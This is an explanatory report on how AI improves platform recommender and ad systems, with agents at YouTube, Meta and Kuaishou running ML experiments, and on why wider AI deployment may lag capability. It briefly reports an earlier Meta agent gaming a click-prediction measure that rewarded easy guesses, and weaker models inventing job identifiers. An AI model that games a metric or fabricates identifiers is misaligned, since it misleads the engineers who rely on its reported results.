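|---|---|
| People using a Meta app each day | +3% |
| Ads shown | +10% |
| Average price per ad | +14% |
| Revenue | +26% |

Meta (2026) published these figures in its results on 21 October. The company showed about 7% more ads per daily user than a year earlier. People may have spent more time in the apps, or Meta may have shown more ads in the same time. The release's operating highlights do not include time spent, which would help to distinguish these explanations. The higher price per ad could reflect better targeting, since advertisers will pay more for an ad that is more likely to produce a sale. It could also reflect stronger demand for advertising in general.

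Some claims are about how fast systems improve rather than how good they are. In late 2025 Meta said that GEM, its advertising model (unrelated to Kuaishou's GEMs), was four times as efficient as its original ranking models at turning data and computing power into better ad performance. It also said that a change to the model's design had doubled the benefit of adding a given amount of data or computing power. If so, the same investment should produce faster progress, but these ratios do not measure how much ad performance improved.

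### What the reported gains leave out

Companies seldom publish failed tests. Chen and colleagues note that an industrial recommender can have hundreds of candidate changes, while a typical paper describes one success. Publication therefore selects for good results, some of which will be partly due to luck. This selection matters less for GEMs, whose gain in total time on the main app is about four times its standard error, than for a result that barely reaches significance. Even successful tests do not always lead to a full launch. Tencent tested CCFormer in five settings, with statistically significant gains in all of them, but *TGR* reports full launches in only two.

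Gains measured in separate tests also overlap. Suppose one change helps a recommender find more cooking videos for people who like cooking, and another improves recommendations on Sunday evenings. Each might add 0.2% in its own test, but the two together might add only 0.3%, because both improve what people who like cooking see on Sunday evenings. A company can measure the combined effect by keeping a small group of users on the old version for several months while everyone else receives the changes. Adding up the individual results instead is likely to overstate the effect.

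Tests can also understate a gain. Kuaishou trains its models continuously on user activity. If the control model learns from what people in the test group watch, it may benefit from the new model's recommendations, which would narrow the measured difference. A week-long trial, like the short tests at Bing, may also miss long-run effects, such as a decline in the extra viewing as people get used to the new recommendations.

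The hardest problem is determining whether more time in an app benefits the user. Zhou and colleagues treat longer watching as evidence of a better experience. That is plausible when someone finishes a video they would otherwise have abandoned, but watch time also rises when someone stays up later than they meant to, and we can't tell these cases apart from watch time alone.

In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay up to $18.59 billion to resolve litigation by 52 attorneys general over teenagers' mental health and social media. TheWrap reports that the company also agreed to measures designed to limit how much children and teenagers use its apps. In its reports to investors, however, Meta presents more time spent in its apps as an achievement of its recommender systems. The settlement does not establish that recommendations caused harm. More cases involving young people are due in the coming months,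 according to The Straits Times' *Meta beats expectations but legal penalties hit profit amid AI race*.

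## How platform improvements and general AI progress feed each other

Large platforms now use the same kinds of language models that set benchmark records, in their products and in the engineering behind them. Their advertising revenue pays for much of the computing that trains new models. Progress on each side therefore helps the other, but a large improvement in a general model often leads to only a small improvement for a platform's users.

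### Language models in search and recommendation

Google began using BERT in its search engine in October 2019. Pandu Nayak, a Google vice-president, wrote at the time that it would help with about one in ten English searches in the United States. He gave the example of a search about whether a Brazilian going to the United States needs a visa. Older methods gave the word "to" too little weight and returned pages for Americans going to Brazil. BERT improved the matching, but Google still returned a list of links.

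Recommender systems use language models to describe content. In Meta's *Third Quarter 2025 Results Conference Call* (2025), finance chief Susan Li said that the company planned to use language models in 2026 to label the topics and keywords in posts and videos. A recommender that relies on who watched a video has little data when the video is new, but a language model can describe the video before anyone has watched it. The model also needs to label each video only once, however many people later see it. The Instagram trial that TheWrap reported used language models for a related task, inferring what people like.

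Google has gone further by generating answers, both in AI Overviews, which are summaries shown with the search results, and in AI Mode, a version of search that works more like a chatbot. AI Overviews had more than a billion monthly users in autumn 2024, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google Q3 Report*. Google is now merging both features with traditional search, according to Free Press Journal's *Google's AI Push Is Lifting Search*, which covers parent company Alphabet's earnings call for the third quarter of 2026. Queries in AI Mode are about three times as long as traditional ones, and one in five involves voice, an image or a document.

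Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said on the call that searches were growing faster than at any time in the past five years, and he credited AI. The comparison has no control group. Search volume is also an ambiguous measure of quality, since a good answer may prompt a follow-up question or make further searches unnecessary.

### Agents that propose and test changes at YouTube

Language models have also taken over some of the engineers' work. *Self-Evolving Recommendation System* (Wang, Wu et al., 2026) describes two agents at YouTube, both running on Google's Gemini models. An engineer gives the first agent a research idea. The agent reads the current ranking model's configuration and a journal of past experiments, writes a change of perhaps ten lines of code, trains the changed model and scores it on recorded data. Once a day, the second agent ranks the candidates and chooses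 which to test on real users. It trains them, starts the A/B tests, records the results and ends tests that look unpromising. Engineers review the final metrics.

The first agent works on three parts of the ranking model: the optimiser, which adjusts the model's numbers during training; the architecture, the network's design; and the reward, which defines the outcome the model should predict. It can compare optimisers and architectures by their prediction error. It can't compare rewards this way because satisfaction is harder to predict than clicks, so a model that predicts only clicks will have a lower error than one that predicts both. Instead, it checks how well the predictions match behavior such as watching a video for a long time.

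The table shows the changes that clearly improved YouTube as a whole. The researchers do not name the two measures.

| Change | All of YouTube | Part of YouTube where it ran |
|---|---|---|
| New optimiser | +0.06% | +0.12% |
| New architecture | +0.06% | +0.14% |
| New reward | +0.05% | +0.17% |
| Retuned reward settings | +0.05% | +0.21% |
| New optimiser, second location | +0.03% | +0.16% |
| New architecture, second location | +0.08% | +1.10% |

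Three other changes had no clear YouTube-wide effect, though two of them together made training eight times as fast. On average, the agents' improvements beat 64% of the changes that engineers had launched by hand over six months, on the YouTube-wide measure. The gains were therefore of ordinary size, and the greater difference was in the number of experiments. Engineers had run roughly one to ten a week, while the agents ran about a hundred. The language model cost about $20,000 over six months, not counting the computing needed to train and test the ranking models.

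### A thousand experiments at Meta

*MLE Agents* (Li, Liang and Raj, 2026) gives a fuller account of the failures. The agents, which used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, worked on the Meta model that ranks the suggestions people see when they tap a search bar. In 31 days they completed 1,097 experiments, each using 64 GPUs (the processors that train most AI models) and typically taking three and a half hours. They accepted 325 changes, and the final model's prediction error was 3.4% lower than the original's.

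Some accepted changes may not have been improvements. The agents accepted a change if it beat a comparison run by at least 0.0005, a threshold based on the average difference between repeated runs. If those differences follow a bell curve and the average was taken over their absolute values, a change with no effect would pass about one time in five, compared with three in ten for the agents' changes.

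In an A/B test lasting more than a week, the final model raised the number of searches by 0.23% (±0.15 percentage points), but it also made suggestions slower to appear. The HSTU paper's rule of thumb clearly does not carry over to this system. Under that rule, a 0.1% reduction in loss raises a company's main metrics by more than 0.5%, so the model's 3.4% reduction should have produced a gain of at least 17%.

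People still made the decisions that determined whether the agents' work was useful. An earlier version of the agents had raised scores on a click-prediction measure that rewarded easy guesses, so its offline gains did not reliably help users. Engineers replaced the measure, suggested ideas when progress stalled and listed approaches that had already failed. They also reviewed the final model and ran the A/B test.

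### How far the agents' work extends

Advertising offers a different opportunity, which is to spread improvements across the dozens of ranking models a large platform may have. Gao, Sunkara and colleagues (2026) explain in *Agentic ML Exploration (A-MLE) for Ads Ranking* that trying an idea on one of Meta's models takes a senior engineer days or weeks, so a method that works on one model spreads slowly to the rest. Their agent did best at transferring such methods. An engineer could approve, change or stop its work after every stage. On one experimental model, the agent reduced the error by 0.44% to 2.56%, depending on its setup, though these results come from offline tests.

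Meta's *Ranking Engineer Agent (REA)* (2026) reports that three engineers, with an agent's help, proposed improvements to eight advertising models, work that would once have taken 16 people. Meta also claims that the agent doubled "average model accuracy" across six models, but this is hard to interpret because Meta does not define the accuracy measure or the baseline.

The largest live gain for a whole app comes from Kuaishou, which reports a 0.561% increase in time spent in the app, about four times the gain from its GEMs recommender. Kuaishou's agents turned 374 ideas into ten launchable changes in three weeks, according to *AgentX* (2026). Other companies give agents less freedom. The agent in *AutoLR* (2026) works alone only until it has tested a candidate on recorded data and prepared it for review.

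So far, agents have been better at applying known ideas than at inventing new ones. In *AutoRSE*, Tian, Fang and colleagues (2026) gave agents 12 hours to improve each of six published recommender systems. Most of the gains came from adjusting settings, changing the training procedure or combining several models. Agents that received ideas from recent research or human experts did substantially better than agents that relied on their own ideas. At Meta, Li and colleagues report several design changes that their team had never tried, but these too came from published research and industry practice.

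Researchers disagree about how much a better language model would help. Gao and colleagues argue that reliability depends more on the harness (the tools, checks and instructions around the model) than on the model itself. But when they varied the model and kept the harness fixed, the weaker models could not do the job at all, and some made up job identifiers. At YouTube, replacing Gemini 2.5 Pro with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash made the agent's results much worse. A general model apparently has to be capable enough before this kind of automation works. Beyond that point, better harnesses can bring further gains even if the model stays the same.

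### Money, chips and research

Advertising brought in $82.0 billion of Alphabet's $127.6 billion in revenue in the third quarter of 2026, according to ABC Color's *Alphabet gana 200.855 millones de dólares en nueve meses* (2026). Meta depends almost completely on advertising, which supplied $50.1 billion of its $51.2 billion in revenue in the third quarter of 2025.

| Third quarter of 2026, $ billion | Alphabet | Meta |
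|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 127.6 | 64.6 |
| Capital spending | 51.4 | 34.9 |
| Free cash flow | −9.1 | −2.1 |

Negative free cash flow means capital spending, much of it on data centers and chips, exceeded cash from operations. Meta spent 80% more than a year earlier. Advertising is still the largest source of funds at both companies, but it no longer covers all their spending.

Alphabet's growth also comes increasingly from selling computing. Its advertising revenue rose by about $8 billion from a year earlier, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Alphabet Google Ad Revenue Up 10.5%* (2026), while its cloud revenue rose by almost $16 billion. Some of the platform's money may help competitors, since Alphabet owns part of Anthropic.

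Companies value tiny improvements because these businesses are so large. A 0.1% increase in Alphabet's advertising revenue would bring in about $330 million a year. But the latest improvements pay for very little of the investment in AI. The seven changes that YouTube's agents made in their first location add up to a gain of about 0.2% on the YouTube-wide measure. If advertising revenue rose in proportion, YouTube would earn an extra $22 million a quarter, or about 0.05% of Alphabet's capital spending. In Yudkowsky's chain-reaction model, reinvesting this revenue in better AI would add almost nothing to the multiplication factor.

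Computing hardware connects the two kinds of progress more directly. In a 2024 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, recalled that the company had once been short of GPUs to train the recommender for Reels. He said Meta then ordered twice as many as it needed for recommendation, in case an unforeseen use arose, which left it with capacity for language models. This is an executive's account of a decision that had already turned out well, so it is weak evidence about how Meta planned its purchases. Chips bought for general AI can also be used to improve the platform. On a 2025 earnings call, Zuckerberg said that if superintelligence took longer than hoped, Meta would use the extra computing power in its core business.

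Google's own AI chip, the TPU, was already helping rank search results when the company announced it in 2016. Pichai now reports strong demand for TPUs from outside customers. Research has spread in a similar way. Google researchers first tested the transformer on translation, which was already a Google product. Meta's *KernelEvolve* (2026) describes an agent that writes kernels, the low-level programs that run a model's calculations on a particular chip. Meta uses the agent for advertising models, but it also works for other AI models.

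### Why platform measures move slowly

Some platform measures are close to a natural limit. Meta's apps already reach 3.64 billion people a day, and people have limited time to spend on them. An improvement in one part of an app may also draw users' time away from another part. The largest gain in the YouTube table was 1.10% in the part of the site where the change ran, but only 0.08% across YouTube. That part may be small, or some of the extra viewing may have come from elsewhere on the site.

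Past engineering work also leaves agents less to improve. In the tests by Tian and colleagues, the agents gained an average of 29.2% on generative recommenders but only 3.1% on click prediction, a much older task. One click-prediction model scored 0.9645 on a scale that ends at 1, so even a perfect model would have been less than 4% better. The two averages use different measures, but they suggest that an agent's gains depend heavily on how much earlier engineers left undone.

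Platforms also have to respond quickly. According to *TGR*, each stage of a recommendation at Tencent must finish within tens of milliseconds, which is too little time for a language model to reason about every request. Tencent instead runs a reasoning model in advance, stores its conclusions as short codes and passes them to a faster model when the user opens the app. The stored conclusions don't reflect anything the user has done since the reasoning model ran.

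High costs may delay the use of a better model but not prevent it. Search Engine Journal reports that Google cut the cost of an AI Overview query by 90% in 18 months while doubling the size of the model. At a steady rate, the cost would have halved about every five and a half months.

Finally, a language model may improve only a small part of the system. Suppose misunderstood queries cause 4% of a search engine's ranking loss. Halving those errors removes 2% of the total loss, and eliminating them removes only 4%. More generally, if a component causes a share *s* of the loss and an improvement removes a fraction *r* of its errors, the total loss falls by *s* × *r*. The table shows what happens if the component's errors halve every year and nothing else changes.

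| Year | Loss from the component | Total loss | Improvement in the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0 | 100.0 | |
| 1 | 2.0 | 98.0 | 2.0% |
| 2 | 1.0 | 97.0 | 1.0% |
| 3 | 0.5 | 96.5 | 0.5% |
| 4 | 0.25 | 96.25 | 0.3% |

The search engine improves less each year, even though the component keeps improving at the same rate. User behavior may change even less than the loss. If the number of searches responded to the loss as it did in Meta's test, the 2% reduction in the first year would raise it by about 0.14%.

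If general models take over more of the system, an advance in transformer design could affect far more than 4% of the loss. Zuckerberg says Meta's recommendations come from "three giant transformers", for Facebook, Instagram and advertising, and the company is trying to combine them into one.

### Do small platform gains mean that AI progress is slow?

A/B tests on platforms can show small gains no matter how fast general AI models improve, because each test measures how much one change alters people's behavior in a mature product. In the eleven months to September 2026, the best score on FrontierMath's hardest problems rose from 20% to 98%. During that period, Meta's largest ranking release for Reels raised Instagram sessions by 0.15%.

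A/B test results can also hide progress in how engineers produce changes, because a 0.06% gain looks the same whether a person or an agent wrote the code. The agents at YouTube and Meta ran long series of experiments with little supervision, which the weaker models in Gao and colleagues' comparison could not do.

Platform results provide some evidence about capability when they show where agents fail. Li and colleagues' agents found their best model well before the end of the campaign, and more computing power did not help them beat it. Tian and colleagues' agents rarely found original ideas. Both results suggest that language models are still weak at some kinds of research, though the models used in both studies had several successors by December 2026.

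### Must a leap in general models soon show up on platforms?

OpenAI's first reasoning models, released in September 2024, were the largest step on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Google's business did not start growing much faster soon afterwards, which suggests that such steps do not quickly produce leaps on platforms. Revenue from Google Services, which includes search, YouTube and subscriptions, grew 13% in the year to the third quarter of 2024 and about 12% a year over the next two years, rising from $76.5 billion to $96.3 billion a quarter.

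Revenue is a crude measure of the benefit of better models because it doesn't show losses they may have prevented. Google might have lost users to chatbots if it had not added AI to search. An A/B test could show how much AI Overviews contribute at a given time, but not how many people would have left for a competitor over two years without them.

A leap is more likely when a general model makes a new product possible. Pichai said the Gemini app has reached a billion users and called it the fastest-growing product in Google's history. This growth does not guarantee a leap in the older measures, since time spent with a chatbot may replace time spent searching.

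Agents could also speed up platform progress by making many more small improvements, but the number of users would limit this. Detecting a gain of 0.05% takes an enormous number of users, and most live tests need at least a week. A company that buys enough computing power can have agents run a hundred times as many offline experiments, but these predict live results imperfectly, and the company cannot expand its user base in the same way.

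## Theoretical and historical arguments on why deployment can lag behind capability

A platform can release a new model to millions of users within days, but a hospital or a factory may need years to change how it works. Narayanan and Kapoor expect much of the economy to adopt AI at the pace of these slower organisations. In *AI as Normal Technology*, their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they predict that AI's transformative effects will arrive "on the timescale of decades". They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" does not mean unimportant.

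### Four stages and their speed limits

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the path from a new idea to a changed economy into four stages. The examples in the table come from Narayanan's slides on the Knight First Amendment Institute essay.

| Stage | What happens | Example | Main limit on speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Researchers develop a method | Large language models | Researchers crowd around popular ideas |
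| Innovation | Companies build products with it | AI code editor | Products need testing in real use |
| Adoption | People and firms start using the products | Individuals making simple apps with AI | Users need time to learn, and reasons to trust the product |
| Diffusion | Organisations, laws and norms adapt | Extreme personalisation | Many parties have to agree to change |

The limit on invention is the least convincing. The number of AI papers was doubling in under two years, but Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that new ideas were replacing old ones nearly as fast. They cite a study of more than a billion citations, which found that new ideas break through less easily in fields that publish more papers. However, benchmark scores have risen quickly since 2024 without a replacement for the transformer, so progress is not necessarily slow when a field's central ideas change slowly. Narayanan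 and Kapoor's forecast does not depend on this limit.

Their main example of slow innovation is the self-driving car. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, became better at chess than any person within hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improve through a similar loop, since better software lets them drive in more conditions, which provides better data for the next version. But that loop has taken more than two decades because safety limited how far engineers could expand each round of testing. Other products depend on knowledge that companies keep secret or never write down.

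Safety concerns also slow adoption. Epic, a maker of hospital software, sold a tool for predicting sepsis that looked accurate in Epic's own tests. In hospitals, it missed two thirds of cases and gave doctors a flood of false alarms. Narayanan and Kapoor reviewed about 50 uses of software that predicts people's behavior, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime, and found that most relied on decades-old statistical techniques.

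Diffusion is the least predictable stage. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* gives the example of air traffic control, which still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology despite the obvious downsides of the delay.

These stages also depend on one another. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, a commentary that Narayanan and Kapoor reviewed in draft, explains that developers need feedback from real use before they can make the next advance. If each round of invention, testing and adoption took four years, five rounds would take twenty years.

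### The later restatement

In their guide, published five months after the essay, Narayanan and Kapoor summarized their thesis: AI brings benefits and harms when people deploy it, and a long chain of events separates a gain in capability from its effect on society. They think that even self-improving AI would not escape the limits on its power, because many of those limits lie outside the system and it could not remove them by improving its own design.

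Narayanan and Kapoor describe their claim that some limits on deployment lie outside the AI system as very weak, and many readers found it almost tautological. The claim is hard to dispute, but their forecast that deployment will take decades also requires those limits to stay tight as AI improves. They also call their view "as much a prescription as a prediction". They want societies to keep some of the limits, including restrictions on experiments with people, so the forecast depends partly on political choices.

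The guide does suggest a test of Narayanan and Kapoor's claims about non-technical barriers. They planned to use their Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which evaluates AI agents, to detect when agents become capable enough to transform a given field, and they wrote that crossing those thresholds would put the claims under much more strain. If firms in a field reorganised within a year or two of agents reaching the threshold, that would be good evidence against the claims.

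### Why electric motors took decades to pay off

Electricity is the standard historical example of such a delay. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes how American factories worked before electricity. A steam engine or water wheel turned long metal shafts that hung from the ceiling, and belts carried power from the shafts to the machines. The machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts, which all turned all day even if only a few machines were running. A breakdown could stop the whole factory.

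Manufacturers probably first drove machinery with electricity in 1883. At first, they replaced the steam engine with a motor and left the shafts and belts in place. At a Connecticut textile mill, one motor drove 1,200 looms. In the 1890s, some factories began to divide their machines into groups, each with a shorter shaft and its own motor. This typically cut coal use by 20% to 25%, but fuel made up only about 0.5% to 3% of production costs, so it saved less than 1% of the total.

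"Unit drive", in which every machine had its own motor, brought much larger gains. Managers could then arrange machines in the order of the work, install overhead cranes where the shafts had been, and extend a building without rehanging shafts. An engineering professor who collected manufacturers' reports in 1901 said output often rose by 20% to 30% or more with the same floor space, machines and workers. These estimates came from enthusiasts, but they were many times larger than the saving on coal.

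Unit drive became common only after the First World War. Toolmakers had to redesign machines they had built for belts, and many small manufacturers had no electricity until the utilities expanded. Faster, Please!'s *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT* quotes the economic historian Paul David, who blamed the delay largely on "the unprofitability of replacing still serviceable manufacturing plants". One shoe factory in Maine used a motor to turn its old shafts until 1962.

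The table combines Devine's figures for electric power with the productivity data he reproduces.

| Year | Electric share of power for machinery | Output per hour worked (1899 = 100) | Annual growth over the previous decade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1899 | under 5% | 100 | 1.4% |
| 1909 | 25% | 114 | 1.3% |
| 1919 | 53% | 128 | 1.1% |
| 1929 | 78% | 220 | 5.6% |

Electricity went from driving almost no machinery to driving half of it without any increase in productivity growth. Productivity growth surged in the 1920s, some 40 years after the first motors. This timing fits the view that factories gained little from electricity until they reorganised, but does not prove it. Nobody collected comprehensive data on which factories used unit drive, where each machine has its own motor, so Devine dates its spread from engineers' debates, machine design and the growth of utilities. Mass production also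 matured in the same period and may explain part of the surge.

David (1990) compared this delay with the slow payoff from computers. In *Understanding Digital Technology’s Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth*, David (2000) gave a more general explanation. A technology with many uses also requires new equipment, skills, forms of organisation and regulations, which typically take decades to put in place. He added that even then, a gain in productivity is not guaranteed.

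### Critics who expect AI to spread faster

*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, argues that they looked at the most cautious institutions, while the most aggressive users will set the pace. A hospital that wants a sepsis predictor has to buy it, connect it to its records and train its staff, but a doctor can type a treatment plan into a chatbot without asking anyone. In one survey the paper cites, 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions.

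Informal use avoids many institutional barriers, but it usually leaves the institution unchanged. A doctor who checks treatment plans with a chatbot may make fewer mistakes, but the hospital still has the same appointments, wards and billing, much like the textile mill that replaced its engine but kept its shafts. The AI Futures Project reasonably replies that the hours people spend using AI don't measure how important that use is. An official could get a formula for setting tariffs from a chatbot in a single session. Informal use may therefore influence important decisions long before it has a visible effect on productivity.

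The group also argues that AI is general and humanlike enough to fit into existing work with almost no effort, much as a lawyer consults a paralegal. The history of the personal computer gives some reason to doubt this. According to David, general-purpose computers replaced dedicated word processors in the 1980s because they were more flexible, but businesses then had to adapt them to each task. Owning a computer could cost a business ten times its purchase price. Office workers did not speed up as much as chips did, because they had to learn more complicated software and choose among more options. But a language model accepts instructions in ordinary language, so it should need less adapting than a computer did in 1985.

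AI may also do some of the adapting itself. Second Thoughts suggests that a sufficiently capable system could fit itself to a job, whereas firms had to redesign jobs around earlier technologies. The AI Futures Project expects superintelligent systems to help remove bureaucratic obstacles as well. How much this would speed up deployment depends on the obstacle. An AI agent could clean a company's data or connect two programs, work that would otherwise take engineers months. It would have less control over how long a drug trial must follow patients or whether a regulator accepts the results.

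Devine reports that in 1905, when factories were electrifying, the Detroit Edison Company offered to lend manufacturers motors and do the engineering and installation for free. Even so, an engineer at General Electric still recommended group drive for many uses in 1926. OpenAI now sends engineers to customers such as the tractor maker John Deere. AI could make such help much cheaper, but Detroit's example suggests that even free help does not make factory owners discard equipment that still works.

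The AI Futures Project points out that a teenager can learn to drive in a few months. It concludes that self-driving cars learned slowly because current AI needs a lot of data, which it expects to change. This is a fair objection to treating two decades as a fixed limit, but proving that a car is safe is a separate task from learning to drive. To show with 95% confidence that a car has a serious failure less than once in a million miles, engineers need about three million miles without such a failure, however quickly the software learned. Good simulations could reduce that number if regulators trusted them.

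Competition could also speed up adoption. Second Thoughts mentions start-ups, lightly regulated countries and companies that ignore the rules, as Uber did with taxi laws. If they gain a large advantage, cautious rivals will have to follow or lose their customers. Something similar happened with electricity, because new factories could install unit drive without scrapping old equipment. The speed depends on how quickly new firms take business from old ones, which is easier in software than in hospitals.

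Some critics accept much of the argument about timing. *AI is not normal technology* agrees that benchmarks do not always measure usefulness and that AI spreads slowly where safety matters. It objects to the word "normal" because AI might change what it means to be human more than any earlier technology did, which could be true even if AI spreads slowly.

### Why fast progress can be a reason to wait

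A firm may delay deploying AI because the technology is improving quickly. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) analyses this choice using real-options theory, which values the ability to postpone an investment. In the model, a firm can deploy AI fully now, run a small pilot, or wait. In the next period, it sees how good AI has become and can deploy then if it has not already.

The firm's surplus in each period is *A* · *k* · *m*, where *A* is the economic importance of the task, *k* is the firm's skill at using AI, and *m* is the quality of the AI. Full deployment has a cost *I* that the firm cannot recover. If AI quality rises from *m*₀ to *M*, a system installed earlier captures only a share *ρ* of the improvement. Leaving out discounting and uncertainty, the choices are worth:

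Deploy: *A**k*₀*m*₀ − *I* + *A*(*k*₀ + *d*)[*m*₀ + *ρ*(*M* − *m*₀)]

Pilot: −*p* + the larger of *A*(*k*₀ + *ℓ*)*M* − *I* and 0

Wait: the larger of *A**k*₀*M* − *I* and 0

Here *p* is the cost of the pilot, *ℓ* is the skill gained from it, and *d* is the skill gained from full deployment.

Suppose a firm would earn $10 million a year from today's AI. Deployment costs $15 million, and a pilot costs $1 million. Either a deployment or a pilot makes the firm 20% better at using AI, and an installed system captures 20% of later improvements. The table shows the value of each choice, in millions of dollars, for three rates of progress.

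| What next year's AI would earn at today's skill | Deploy now | Pilot | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 7.5 | −1 | 0 |
| 20 | 9.4 | 8 | 5 |
| 30 | 11.8 | 20 | 15 |

The firm should deploy now if AI improves slowly. If AI's earning power triples in a year, running a pilot is better, and even doing nothing beats full deployment. Faster progress makes every choice more valuable, but it adds least to full deployment because the installed system can't take advantage of it.

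Uncertainty also favors a pilot. Suppose next year's AI is equally likely to earn $10 million or $30 million. The average is still $20 million, so immediate deployment remains worth $9.4 million. The pilot's value rises from $8 million to $9.5 million because the firm can decline to deploy if the AI would earn only $10 million.

The result depends heavily on *ρ*. In the bottom row of the table, deploying now becomes the best choice if the installed system captures more than about 54% of the improvement. A chatbot subscription captures nearly all of it, because the provider replaces the AI model and the customer doesn't have to change anything. A claims department rebuilt around the quirks of one AI model may capture very little. In this framework, the difference in *ρ* can explain why employees take up chatbots quickly while their employers put off larger changes.

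Tewari leaves out competition, but a firm that waits could lose customers to a rival. The basic model also has only two periods. In a continuous-time version, greater uncertainty raises the level AI has to reach before the firm commits. Fast progress could therefore give the firm a reason to delay while also bringing AI to that level sooner.

### A lag alone does not make use grow slowly

A simple model shows what a delay does to growth. Let *F* be feasible use, the amount of work for which AI would be worth using, and let *U* be actual use. Suppose that use catches up at a rate proportional to the gap:

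*dU*/*dt* = *k*(*F* − *U*)

In this equation, *k* is the catch-up rate. If *k* were 0.25 a year and *F* stayed constant, closing half the gap would take almost three years.

Now let *F* grow exponentially at a rate *g*. If *U* is a constant share *c* of *F*, then *U* must also grow at rate *g*, so *cg* = *k*(1 − *c*). The share is therefore

*c* = *k*/(*k* + *g*)

If feasible use grows eightfold a year, *g* is the natural logarithm of 8, or about 2.08. With *k* at 0.25, actual use settles at about 11% of what is feasible. Once that share is steady, actual use also grows eightfold a year, and it equals what was feasible only about 13 months earlier.

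The table starts with one unit of feasible use and no actual use. It compares a model with a constant catch-up rate to two variants, one that caps use at 100 units and one in which the catch-up rate falls as fast as feasible use grows.

| Year | Feasible use | Use, constant *k* | Use, ceiling of 100 | Use, *k* falls eightfold a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 64 | 6.8 | 6.8 | 0.5 |
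| 3 | 512 | 55 | 27 | 0.7 |
| 4 | 4,096 | 440 | 43 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 32,768 | 3,517 | 55 | 1.2 |

With a constant *k*, the share of AI in use stays at 11% while the amount in use grows explosively. The ceiling slows growth to about 30% in the fifth year. With the falling catch-up rate, use rises by only about a quarter of a unit a year.

For use to grow slowly without a ceiling, the catch-up rate *k* has to fall almost as fast as feasible use rises. Halving *k* every year would not be enough, because use would still end up growing fourfold a year. The rate would fall fast enough if organisations could absorb only a fixed amount of change each year, however much AI could do.

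Electrification did not follow that pattern. If all factory machinery was suitable for electric power from 1899, the catch-up rate *k* rose from about 0.02 a year in the first decade to 0.05 in the second and 0.08 in the third. Electrification was gradual because *k* was low and feasible use could not exceed 100% of machinery. If feasible use of AI grew eightfold a year, a *k* of 0.05 would leave actual use at about 2% of feasible use, but actual use would still grow eightfold a year. Electrification therefore supports the case for a long delay in AI deployment, but it supports the case for slow growth only if feasible use of AI also has a ceiling.

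Chen (2026), in *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand*, builds one into a model of the economy. AI capability grows exponentially, while the share of suitable tasks that firms automate follows an S-curve:

*d*(*t*) = *d*_max/(1 + e^(−*κ*(*t* − *t*₀)))

Here *d*_max is the ceiling, *κ* is the speed of diffusion and *t*₀ is the midpoint of the curve. In Chen's central case, AI can eventually do 60% of all tasks and firms automate 80% of those, so automation stops at 48% of tasks. The remaining tasks need physical work or human judgment, or the law requires a person to do them, or checking the AI's work costs too much. These are assumptions for a stress test, and better robots or different laws would raise the ceiling. A high *κ* would take firms most of the way to the ceiling within a few years, so a ceiling does not guarantee a gradual rise.

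### When fast capability and gradual deployment can coexist

Capability can grow much faster than use for years if the gains do little to increase feasible use. A benchmark score may rise from 90% to 99% without making AI worth using for a job that tolerates one error in a thousand. In the catch-up model, such gains barely change *F*, but *F* could rise abruptly if reliability passed the required level in many jobs at around the same time.

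If feasible use grows quickly, deployment stays gradual only if something caps actual use or slows the rate at which it catches up. Demand can cap use, because a company needs only so many contracts reviewed, however cheap the review becomes. The need for human involvement can slow the catch-up. An insurer may have only a few people who understand its claims process well enough to redesign it, and they can manage perhaps one redesign a year. In Tewari's model, faster progress can also slow the catch-up, because firms may choose to wait for the next system. Developers can also withhold a capable model from the public.

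These restraints last only if better AI does not weaken them. If agents could redesign the claims process themselves, the insurer's few experts would no longer limit how fast it deploys AI. If deployed systems could switch easily to newer models, firms would have less reason to wait. Competition must also be mild, because an insurer that loses a tenth of its customers each year to a faster rival does not have time for a long series of pilots. Gradual deployment is therefore most likely to last where the law requires human approval, mistakes have serious consequences and new firms find it hard to enter.

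AI could have fast effects even if most of the economy adopts it slowly. The AI Futures Project expects AI laboratories, governments and the military to matter most, and the laboratories already use their latest models in their own research. If that greatly speeds up AI research, capability could pull further ahead of deployment while most firms change little. Narayanan and Kapoor think building powerful AI also depends on things that better technical design cannot supply, so they expect even the laboratories to run into limits outside their control.

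## Surveys and workplace experiments on adoption and its yield

The US Census Bureau asks a large sample of businesses every two weeks whether they use AI. At the start of 2024, 4.6% of them did, according to the think tank EIG, and by September 2025 the share had risen to 10%. The question covered only AI used "in producing goods or services". In November 2025 the bureau began asking about AI in any business function, and this change raised the share to 17.3%, a larger increase than in the 20 months to September.

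The old survey question missed a lot of AI use in office work. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, calculates that the new question raised measured adoption by 47% in professional services and by 159% in manufacturing. Many manufacturers presumably use AI for marketing or accounting but not on the production line.

Growth since then has been modest. The share moved between 17% and 20% from December 2025 to May 2026, according to the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, in *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026), reports a rise from 18% to 22% over eight months. Between December and May, use grew among firms with at least 20 employees but did not change significantly among smaller ones. In early May, use was about 14% in retail and almost 40% in the information sector,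 according to Digital Watch's *US Census Bureau reports higher AI adoption among larger firms*.

Surveys of workers give higher figures. The economists Bick, Blandin and Deming survey a national sample of working-age Americans every quarter. In November 2025, 41% of workers said they used generative AI for their jobs, up from 31% a year earlier. Counting from each technology's first mass-market product, they found that generative AI has spread at work about as fast as the personal computer did. With home use included, it has spread faster than the personal computer or the internet. After two years, 39.5% of adults used it, according to CFO Dive, compared with 20% for the internet after two years and 20% for personal computers after three.

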